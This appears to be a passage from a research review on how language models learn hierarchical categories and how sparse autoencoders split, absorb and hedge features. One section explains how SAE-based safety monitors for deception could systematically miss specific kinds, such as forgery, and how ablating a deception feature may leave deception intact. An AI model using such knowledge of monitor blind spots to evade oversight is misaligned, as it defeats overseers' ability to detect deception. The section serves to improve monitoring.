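Another of their results suggests that those abstractions are not fully general. In "the person that Optimus spoke with", the noun that would normally follow "with" has moved to the front. The model began to treat such relative clauses differently from ordinary ones at a median training step of 950 for reciprocal verbs and 1,900 for dative verbs. A single rule for relative clauses should have affected both classes at once. The model apparently learned the construction for one class at a time, although differences in frequency might also explain the gap.

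### Learners that only memorise

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied with simulated learners that cannot represent classes. Each learner estimates a verb's distribution only from data on that verb. The classes exist only in the artificial data, where verbs of the same class prefer some of the same words.

The simplest learner is free of noise. Its estimate moves in a straight line from the uniform distribution to the verb's true distribution P:

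$$\hat{P}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{Uniform} + \alpha P$$

Class differences appeared first in 85% of 5,400 runs and individual differences in 12%. In the remaining 3%, neither met its criterion.

The criteria produce most of this order. The class criterion is relative and requires only that verbs of different classes diverge more than verbs of the same class. The criterion for individual verbs is absolute and requires an average divergence above 0.01. While the estimates are still close to uniform, all divergences grow roughly with the square of α. If verbs in the same class diverge by 0.0001 and verbs in different classes by 0.00015, the class criterion can already be met. The criterion for individual verbs is not met until α is about ten times larger, even though verbs within a class have differed from the start.

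A second learner counts actual words, so chance affects what it learns. It starts with k imaginary occurrences of every word, so a larger k makes it less sensitive to each observation.

| k | Class differences first | Individual differences first | Tie | Neither detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

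When k is small, one unusual word is enough to separate a verb from the rest of its class. A single word has little effect when k is large, and the words that the whole class prefers are more likely to appear. The same memorising learner can therefore learn either general or specific categories first, depending on k.

This shows that we can't infer an abstraction-first mechanism from the order of onsets. It also weakens the comparison with the counting learner, which may have been more sensitive to individual observations than GPT-2 rather than less abstract. It doesn't challenge Jian and Manning's description of GPT-2, whose predictions differed by class at least as early as they differed by verb. Houghton and Kapatsinski don't claim to have shown that GPT-2 is a memoriser, and their simulations can't show how sensitive GPT-2 is. They used a vocabulary of 1,000 words and artificial preferences,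 so their values of k don't transfer to a model with about 50,000 tokens.

Knowledge of a verb class may not be separable from knowledge of the individual verbs in it. The properties that distinguish "give" include preferences it shares with "sell". If the vectors for the two verbs share a component, learning about "give" involves learning about its class.

### Facts that a memoriser could not predict

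A stronger test is whether a model extends a fact to an item it has never seen paired with that fact. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, ran such a test on Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They invented eight entities and arranged them in a three-level tree, where entities in the same branch share properties. Then they continued the models' normal training while mixing in sentences that stated these properties in made-up words. For example, they included a sentence stating that a "bisder" "chubbles bragely", but none stating this about the "ruper", its nearest relative.

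For the ruper, the models came to give the property a higher probability than properties of more distant entities. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues left out the shared properties that defined the tree. A learner that treats each entity separately could not produce the difference with or without those shared properties. Clustering the entities' vectors recovered the whole tree in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and nearly the whole tree in a small Pythia model. The same method failed on the models before they had seen the invented sentences, so the clustering did not create the tree by itself. Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is more direct evidence that such text can produce hierarchical geometry than earlier correlations were.

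The experiment does not measure separately when the models learn each level of the tree, so it does not show which levels they learn first. It does show that, given the same data, larger Pythia models memorised the stated facts faster but generalised along the tree more slowly. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that small models gain more from representing entities by what they share because they can't store every fact quickly enough.

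### An artificial grammar with three levels

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, measured when a small transformer learned each of three levels of categories. Their artificial sentences consist of a word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, plus a filler word at the beginning or end. Each category has 40 words. N, P and Q split into halves, and the halves of P and Q split again into quarters. A word from the first quarter of P can precede only the ten words in the first quarter of Q, and the other quarters pair up in the same way.

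In one model, the embeddings of the P and Q words formed two groups by step 24,000, one for each category. The halves separated by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. Wang and colleagues then trained 100 more models and added up the probabilities that each gave to the correct category, half and quarter of Q. On average, the total rose first for the category and last for the quarter.

The second measurement could not have come out in the reverse order. Every word in a quarter also belongs to the half and to the whole category, so the total for the quarter can never exceed the other two. It would be fairer to measure the share of Q's probability that falls on the correct half and the share of that half's probability that falls on the correct quarter, because either share could rise first.

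The model's mistakes are better evidence. At step 15,000, the 40 most probable continuations of one test sentence were the 40 words of Q, in mixed order. Only ten of them had followed that kind of beginning in training. Memorisation alone would not explain why the other 30 ranked above words from N or P, which had never appeared in that position either. This is the same kind of error as the flying salmon, and it shows that the model had learned the category before its subdivisions.

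It is less clear how far this extends to other models. The transformer had one layer and four-dimensional embeddings, which left little room for fine distinctions. The grammar also favours the broad categories. In the original word order, words from M, N and P all precede Q, but only N and P indicate the correct half, and only P indicates the correct quarter. The broader patterns therefore have more support in the data, so the order of learning agrees with the theory of Saxe and colleagues. A grammar in which the narrow patterns had more support would be a stricter test.

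### WordNet categories in Pythia's unembedding vectors

He, Shen and colleagues (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026) tracked is-a categories during the training of real language models. At each of 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, they trained linear probes on the unembedding vectors to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. They fitted each probe to two thirds of the words and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was averaged over members and non-members, so chance is 50%. The median rose from 49.9% before training to 87.4% at the end.

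All 35 categories became decodable by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. By then, the result for every category also exceeded nearly all results from random groups of similar words and from shuffled labels. To rule out a simpler explanation, He and colleagues kept all forms of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", on the same side of the split. The early rise remained, and the final median fell only to 84.1%.

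The very early appearance of broad categories is equally consistent with coarse-to-fine learning and simultaneous learning. He and colleagues did not test whether "bird" or "songbird" became decodable later than "animal". Pythia's checkpoints are also too sparse in this period to show a 50-step lead like the one in GPT-2, with none between steps 512 and 1,000. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the onsets for these broad categories ranged from step 128 to step 2,000, so something other than breadth must account for the spread.

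Word frequency is one possible explanation for why networks seem to learn general categories first. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) found in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* that the vectors of frequent words settled sooner than those of rare words in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo 7B. The vectors of less frequent words still kept traces of their random starting positions at the end of training. A broad category contains many common words, so a model meets examples of it in almost every batch, while a narrow category may consist of a few rare words. The narrow category could then seem to be learned later only because the model has seen fewer examples of it.

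The work on Pythia also makes it less certain when GPT-2 learned its verb classes, because that timing was inferred from the model's predictions. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, a probe on the final internal state could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512. The model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance, because its unembedding vectors had not yet aligned with that information. GPT-2's internal states may likewise have distinguished individual verbs before its predictions did. The predictions would still have shown class differences first if the unembedding vectors began by separating broad groups of nouns, such as people and places.

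To compare levels fairly, researchers could train probes for nested categories, such as animal, bird and songbird, on both the internal states and the unembedding vectors. The probes would need equal numbers of words with similar frequencies, and the checkpoints would need to be only a few dozen training steps apart.

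## How sparse autoencoders split and absorb general concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from a network's internal vectors without using labels, whereas a probe can find only the categories for which researchers have labels. Researchers then inspect the SAE's features to see which concepts they match, which could reveal hierarchies that nobody thought to test for. But the size of the dictionary partly determines how general its features are, and a feature that appears to represent a general concept can stay inactive on common examples of it.

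### From neurons to dictionaries

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, with most directions nearly at right angles to each other. The concepts interfere with each other only slightly as long as few are present at once. If this is right, we should be able to write each internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary that has many more entries than the space has dimensions.

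An SAE learns such a dictionary with two layers. The encoder gives each feature i an activation on the vector x:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active with some strength. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

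Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours few features, and λ sets its weight. Including the length $\lVert d_i\rVert$ stops the SAE from avoiding the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Neither term of the loss measures meaning or generality, so any hierarchy among the features has to come from the vectors or from the pressure to be sparse.

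Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method at about the same time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues then scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), training SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. These results, obtained without labels on a commercial model, helped make SAEs a main tool for listing a network's concepts.

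### Feature splitting

When the dictionary grows, several specific features often replace one general feature. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, one each for letters, digits and strings that encode readable text, and the one with 16,384 had many more. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that in Claude 3 Sonnet, a "San Francisco" feature became two features in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest.

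Splitting could reveal the network's own hierarchy, with each dictionary size showing a different level. Several findings support this. The specific features point in similar directions to the general one, and they differ in both their effects and the inputs that activate them. A general feature for "the" in mathematical writing makes continuations such as "denominator" more likely, while a narrower one for machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Similar features also appear in separately trained networks. When Bricken and colleagues matched each feature with its closest counterpart from a second transformer, the median activation correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

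But splitting could also be an artefact of dictionary size. A clustering method that has to produce more clusters will produce smaller ones, even if the points are spread evenly and have no levels. In Claude 3 Sonnet, whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often the concept occurred. The frequency above which a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. That dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name all of them. A missing feature therefore doesn't mean that the network lacks the concept, and the level at which a dictionary stops splitting reflects how common the concepts are.

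Bricken and colleagues suggested a position between these two readings. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of "true features", often in clusters of similar features, and that a small dictionary summarises them less specifically. On this view, the similarity within each cluster is a property of the network, but the general feature that summarises the cluster comes from the small dictionary. They also noticed that features could merge as well as split as the dictionary grew, which made the refinement more complex than a tree.

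### Do SAEs find canonical units?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would reveal a network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

Leask and colleagues tested whether smaller SAE dictionaries were complete by adding features from larger ones and checking whether reconstruction improved. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Some added features made reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. Others improved it, so larger dictionaries must contain new information as well as split versions of the smaller ones' features. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, the researchers classified 657 as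 new because no direction in the 768-feature dictionary was similar enough. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs that activated it, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher.

Atomicity fails for a different reason. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination and describe the same object by activating only "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary, even though the combinations add no information.

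To look for such combinations in GPT-2, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The components resembled the features of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. When a language model had to match descriptions of the components to one of five original features, it chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong options were random features, so the descriptions only had to roughly resemble the right feature for the model to pick it.

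These results are strong evidence against the idea that specific features are indivisible, but not against a hierarchy. If a child concept's vector is the sum of its parent's vector and a refinement, as Park and colleagues proposed, we should expect to find "scientist" inside "Einstein". But the capital E component shows that not all the components are parent concepts. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and its components presumably depend on its own dictionary size. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small models, and none of their dictionaries had millions of features. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

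Geometry also gives a reason to doubt that a larger dictionary would eventually isolate every concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. With a ReLU encoder, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If two dogs lie at 1 and 3 on a line and a cat lies at 2, every feature that is active on both dogs is also active on the cat, so no combination of such features can single out the dogs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting does not work for all hierarchical concepts, because a child concept may be impossible to separate from the rest of its parent in this way.

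### Why the sparsity penalty produces absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature remains but stops activating on inputs where a more specific feature already represents its content. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the problem and proved that sparsity encourages it.

In a simple example, 100 inputs are about animals, and 30 of those are about dogs. The animal vector a and the dog refinement r both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. We ignore what distinguishes the other animals, so the network represents each dog input as a + r and each of the other 70 inputs as a. Two dictionaries reconstruct all 100 inputs perfectly.

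| | Separate entries | Absorbing entries |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the animal feature | a | a |
| Direction of the dog feature | r | a + r |
| Active on the 70 other animals | animal | animal |
| Active on the 30 dogs | animal and dog | dog |
| Total activations | 70 + 60 = 130 | 70 + 30 = 100 |
| Animals that the animal feature misses | 0% | 30% |

The second dictionary uses 30 fewer activations because its dog entry already includes the animal vector. Its animal feature has encoder weights a − r, which switch the feature off for dogs. The feature's activation is (a − r) · a = 1 on other animals and (a − r) · (a + r) = 1 − 1 = 0 on dogs.

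Training can also reach this solution gradually. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, so that the animal feature has encoder weights a − δr and the dog feature has direction r + δa. Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ, and the sum of the activations is

$$30\,(2 - \delta) + 70$$

which falls steadily from 130 to 100. The penalty given earlier also counts the length of each direction. Since a + r has length √2, the total penalty at δ = 1 is 70 + 30 × 1.41 ≈ 112 instead of 100, but this is still less than 130. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of SAEs that keep only the largest activations, because using fewer features on dogs frees up places for others. (With less regular data, the general feature may only weaken instead of switching off.)

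Absorption can happen more often in larger dictionaries. If cats make up another 25 of the 100 animals and get their own absorbing entry, the animal feature misses 55% of animals. If every kind of animal gets one, the animal feature never activates and the split is complete.

Absorption also disrupts the most direct way to find is-a relations in a dictionary, which is to check whether the inputs that activate one feature are a subset of those that activate another. Every dog is an animal, but after complete absorption the inputs that activate the dog feature don't overlap with those that activate the animal feature, so dog and animal look mutually exclusive. For this reason, Olson and colleagues may have undercounted the features that cover whole WordNet categories in a vision model. The dog feature's decoder direction still includes the animal vector, while the animal feature's encoder weights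 include a negative dog component. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this asymmetry to recover hierarchies.

### The word "short" and the letter S

Chanin and colleagues showed that absorption happens in real models by testing spelling, where the right answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's vectors for the word. They then compared each probe with the SAE feature that best matched it, using published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. "Words that start with S" is a general category that contains much narrower ones, such as the single word "short".

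None of the SAEs matched the probes' average F1 score. The sparsest SAEs tended to have first-letter features with few false alarms but many misses, while the least sparse tended to have the opposite problem.

One dictionary for layer 3 had a feature that appeared to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on "snake", "soggy" and "steam" but not on "short", which activated a separate feature for that word. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, compared with 0.52 for the main feature. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction as the main feature normally does.

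Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model relied on this contribution.

1. They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect.
2. They removed the component along the S probe from the "short" feature's direction and repeated the test. The feature no longer had a significant effect.

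The model had therefore represented and used the first letter of "short". The error was in the dictionary's description of the model, so an inactive general feature is not evidence that a network does not represent the general concept.

To estimate how common absorption is, the study counted a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, all the main features for its letter were inactive, and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than any other. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B also showed absorption. The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several features absorb the letter together or the main feature is weakly active. It also covers Gemma only up to layer 17, because the model then moves the information about the letter to a different position in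 the text.

Ordinary splitting caused less trouble than absorption. One dictionary had two features for words that start with L, one for lower case and one for capitals. Using both features instead of one raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and a researcher can easily recognise and combine them. With absorption, the missing cases may be spread over many features that each seem to be about a single word.

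The experiment covers only spelling, so it doesn't measure how often "dog" absorbs "animal". But the derivation applies to any parent and child concepts that the network represents as a sum, and taxonomic concepts meet that condition if Park and colleagues' theory is roughly right.

### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few entries mixes related concepts together, because describing two concepts imperfectly can give a lower reconstruction error than describing one of them perfectly.

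The same 100 animals illustrate this if the dictionary has room for only one feature. If the feature's direction is a, it reconstructs the 70 other animals perfectly but omits the refinement r for each of the 30 dogs, for a total squared error of 30. The best single direction is proportional to a + 0.37r, which reduces the total error to about 19 but adds some of the dog refinement to the reconstruction of every other animal. A stronger sparsity penalty does not remove this mixture, because the feature is active on the same inputs either way. In a simulation where the child occurred in 20% of the parent's examples, the learned direction contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the 0.24 that the same calculation gives for that frequency.

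| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the dictionary | parent and child | only one of the two |
| Effect on the parent feature | inactive on the child's examples | direction contains part of the child |
| Cause | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | more absorption | less hedging |
| Relation between the concepts | hierarchy | any correlation |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old feature had been hedging, its direction should lose some of what the new features now represent. For Gemma 2 2B, the old directions shifted towards or away from the new ones more than expected from a random baseline at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536. The effect was much larger at 4,096 features and below. In one case, a new feature responded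 to style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that lost most to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking to style sheets.

Hedging occurred at every dictionary size in these experiments, and very large dictionaries still lack features for many concepts. The same SAE can therefore hedge on rare concepts and absorb general concepts into common ones. Chanin and colleagues suspect that both problems help explain why SAEs have done worse than simple probes at detecting concepts. Some newer SAE designs are meant to reduce absorption, but those that do so by training small dictionaries inside a large one can increase hedging.

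### What absorption means for safety monitoring

One proposed use of SAEs is to monitor a language model for dangerous behaviour by tracking the relevant features. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and security flaws in code, though they warned against reading too much into their existence. Absorption could cause such monitoring to miss some cases. For example, a feature for deception could be active on many kinds of deception but inactive on forged documents, because forgery has its own feature.

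Such misses would be systematic. A monitor that misses 30% of cases at random still has a good chance of catching someone who tries repeatedly, but one that misses every forgery won't detect forgery however often someone attempts it. The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that common kinds of a behaviour are the most likely to get their own features, so the monitor may miss familiar cases as well as obscure ones.

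The usual way of interpreting features does little to reveal the inputs they miss. For each of several features, Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well about 1,000 activations matched the proposed meaning. This measures false alarms but not misses, because the sample includes only inputs on which the feature is active. They acknowledged that misses were harder to measure. One feature responded to misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs in computer code, but they had not established that it covered all coding errors and suspected that many other error features existed. A feature can also respond to more than its label suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is named for its strongest activations but is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

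Absorption can also undermine attempts to change a model's behaviour. Switching off the general deception feature would leave deception intact wherever a more specific feature represents it. In the spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the correct letter's feature and activating another letter's. This worked completely for some words and had no effect on others, as expected with absorption.

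A probe trained on labelled examples avoids this failure because it has no sparsity penalty. But it needs examples of the behaviour in advance, whereas an SAE can find concepts that nobody was looking for. With either tool, average accuracy is a poor measure of safety. A detector that catches 97% of deceptive outputs could still miss every instance of one kind of deception that makes up the other 3%, so developers need to test each known kind separately.

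## Sparse autoencoders designed for hierarchy, and how well they work

An ordinary SAE can lower its loss by splitting a general feature into specific ones, or by switching the general feature off wherever a specific one is active (absorption). Since 2025, researchers have proposed SAEs that keep general and specific features active together. Some change only the training loss, while others tie each specific feature to one or more general ones. Several have greatly reduced absorption in spelling tests, but it is harder to show that their features form meaningful hierarchies.

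### Nested dictionaries and nested sparsity

Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues applied Matryoshka training to SAEs in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their dictionary contains several smaller ones, each consisting of its first m features, and each has to reconstruct the input on its own. Apart from a term that revives inactive features, training minimises

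$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first m features. As with Matryoshka embeddings, this favours putting the most widely useful information first.

The earlier example of 100 animals shows how this discourages absorption. The network represents the 30 dogs as *a* + *r* and the other 70 animals as *a*. Suppose the small dictionary has one entry and the large one has two.

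1. With separate entries for a and r, the small dictionary contains only the animal feature. It omits r for each dog, so its squared error is 30.
2. With absorbing entries, the animal feature is inactive on dogs. The small dictionary then misses the whole of a + r, which has a squared length of 2, so its error is 60.
3. The large dictionary reconstructs every input perfectly in both cases.

Absorption still reduces the number of activations, but it now doubles the error of the small dictionary. However, nesting also causes some hedging. If the dog feature stays inactive on other animals, the animal direction that minimises the combined error is about a + 0.21r, so the reconstruction of every animal includes a little of the dog refinement.

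For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with dictionaries of 65,536 features, each containing four smaller dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048 features. With an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed an average of one feature per letter, rather than three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

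*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) nests the number of active features instead of the dictionary size. Its SAE reconstructs the input from, for example, the 64 strongest activations, then the 128 strongest, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors. A general feature that drops out of the top 64 can still improve the later reconstructions, so training creates less pressure to switch it off.

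### A small dictionary for each parent

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Mark Muchane, Sean Richardson and colleagues built the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Park and colleagues' geometry, in which a child is its parent's vector plus a refinement, inspired the design. The H-SAE has a top-level dictionary and attaches a small dictionary, called an expert, to each of its features. The reconstruction is

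$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \left( z_j d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x) \right)$$

where $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the activation and direction of parent j, $V_j$ maps the input to a space of four or eight dimensions, and $U_j$ maps the expert's output back. Each expert has 16 or 64 child features and uses only one at a time. A child can never be active without its parent, and the SAE saves computation by running only the experts whose parents are active. The design assumes that there are two levels and that siblings exclude each other, as dog breeds mostly do.

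An H-SAE reconstructed vectors from Gemma 2 2B about as well as a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation, and it showed less absorption. It also used more similar sets of features for translations of the same text. The sets of eight strongest features for English and French versions differed by 8.4 entries on average out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE.

Some of the learned groups make sense but are not is-a hierarchies, in which each child is a kind of its parent. A parent feature for marriage had child features for engagement and divorce, which are not kinds of marriage. A parent feature for the San Francisco Bay Area had a child feature for Stanford, which is part of the Bay Area.

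### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the usual encoder with a step-by-step search called matching pursuit.

1. Find the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the input.
2. Subtract that feature's contribution. The remainder is at right angles to the feature's direction.
3. Repeat the search on the remainder.

If the search finds "animal" first, it can use "dog" to describe what is left. The design assumes that a network's vectors can be split up this way, with each feature at right angles to the features it refines. Costa and colleagues caution that this assumption may fit flat or entangled concepts poorly, and that a search that always takes the best next step may not find the best overall description.

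This procedure does not prevent absorption. Suppose the dictionary contains both the animal direction a and the combined direction (a + r)/√2. A dog input, a + r, has a dot product of 1 with the animal direction and 1.41 with the combined one. The search therefore picks the combined direction, which reconstructs the whole input, so the animal feature stays inactive. This may be why Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found in *Tree SAE* that the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed GPT-2 small's vectors better than the other designs they tested, but had more splitting and absorption than a standard SAE.

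### Why co-activation is not enough

Most SAEs don't specify which features are parents of which. Researchers usually infer that one feature is the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. Cao and colleagues showed two ways this test can fail. One feature was active on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, yet the test identified it as the parent of most of the specific features. Another feature responded to words for time, such as "today" and "morning". One of its apparent children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was also weakly active on those words.

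They therefore added a condition on directions. Let $d_c^*$ be the direction of the child concept according to a linear probe, and let $d_c$ and $d_p$ be the SAE's directions for the child and the parent. The score is

$$S = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\ d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

A pair's score is high only if both features help reconstruct the child concept. For a dog input a + r, separate features for a and r each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the dog direction, so the pair scores 0.71. The time and political features scored much lower as a pair.

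The Tree SAE arranges features in up to four layers, assigns each child feature to one parent feature, and switches the child off whenever the parent is inactive. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the features up to each layer have to reconstruct the input, which encourages parents to represent part of what their children represent. Training periodically moves inactive children to parents whose inputs are still poorly reconstructed.

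On GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE roughly matched the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and far more of its feature pairs met both conditions for a parent and child. The comparison of pairs favours the Tree SAE because its design enforces the activation condition and encourages the direction condition. Many of the Tree SAE's features also never activated, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure.

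### Features with several parents

A tree cannot place "spoon" under both cutlery and container. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, introduced a graph SAE that gives each feature no parent, one parent or several. It evaluates a set of parents as a whole instead of adding links one at a time. All the proposed parents should usually be active when the child is. The child also has to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. The third criterion measures how well the parents' combined contribution matches the child's:

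$$S_{\text{rep}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert z_c d_c - \sum_{p} z_p d_p \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert z_c d_c \rVert^2}$$

where z is a feature's activation, d is its direction, and the averages cover inputs on which the child is active. Suppose that a spoon feature contributes one unit of cutlery, one unit of container and half a unit of its own refinement, all at right angles, and that both parents have an activation of 1. With both parents, the score is 1 − 0.25/2.25 = 0.89. With cutlery alone, it is 0.44, so the pair wins.

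After building the graph, the method moves the parents' share of each child's direction back to the parents, adds features for persistent errors, and builds the graph again. One round of this reallocation reduced absorption in an already trained SAE from 42% to 28%. But reallocation conflicts somewhat with the matching criterion, because a child feature that contained only its refinement, orthogonal to its parents, would get a negative score. The method could therefore miss the cleanest hierarchies.

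The graph SAE recovered every feature's set of parents in a simulation with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A standard SAE also found all 24 features, so recovering the right features doesn't guarantee the right links. On Gemma 2 2B, 65% of the graph SAE's 30,720 features had no links. Of the features with parents, 24% had more than one, and the longest chain had nine levels. One feature for appellants in lawsuits had three parents, which responded to appeals courts, forms of the word "appeal" and parties to litigation. All three were active on 91% of the tokens that activated the child.

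Shen and colleagues compared several designs on fresh text. A parent-child link passed if it predicted activations reliably, the child added information, and a language model judged the relation meaningful without being told which method had produced it.

| Design | Absorption score | Links that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, links inferred afterwards | 51.4 | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka SAE, links inferred afterwards | 12.7 | 25.4% |
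| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 18.8% |
| HSAE, another tree design | 10.2 | 51.1% |
| Graph SAE | 9.2 | 69.6% |

The Tree SAE had the lowest absorption but the fewest valid links, so low absorption evidently doesn't guarantee meaningful links. The graph SAE leads partly because two of the tests resemble the criteria it uses to select links. On the more independent test of meaning, it scored 77% for children with one parent and 75% for those with several, compared with 69% and 58% for the standard SAE.

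### Seven requirements for a feature hierarchy

Results are hard to compare when each group tests its own design. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements and a way to measure each without labels.

| Requirement | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: each feature has a coherent meaning | Average similarity of the images that activate it, with more weight for stronger activations |
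| Hierarchical abstractness: children are more specific than parents | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more similar to one another than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity: children of one parent belong together | Similarity between the siblings' average images |
| Activation implication: an active child comes with an active parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
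| Activation dominance: the parent is at least as strong as the child | How often this holds when both are active |
| Frequent refinement: an active parent usually has an active child | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Conditional correlation: parents and children strengthen together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child when any child is active |

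These requirements are looser than set inclusion, since they allow "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis". To validate the measurements of structure, Grandien and colleagues applied them to ImageNet's class hierarchy, and the child measured as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs. But random groups of classes would probably also pass this test, because images from several unrelated classes are less alike than images from one class. Sibling similarity is therefore needed to rule out arbitrary groups.

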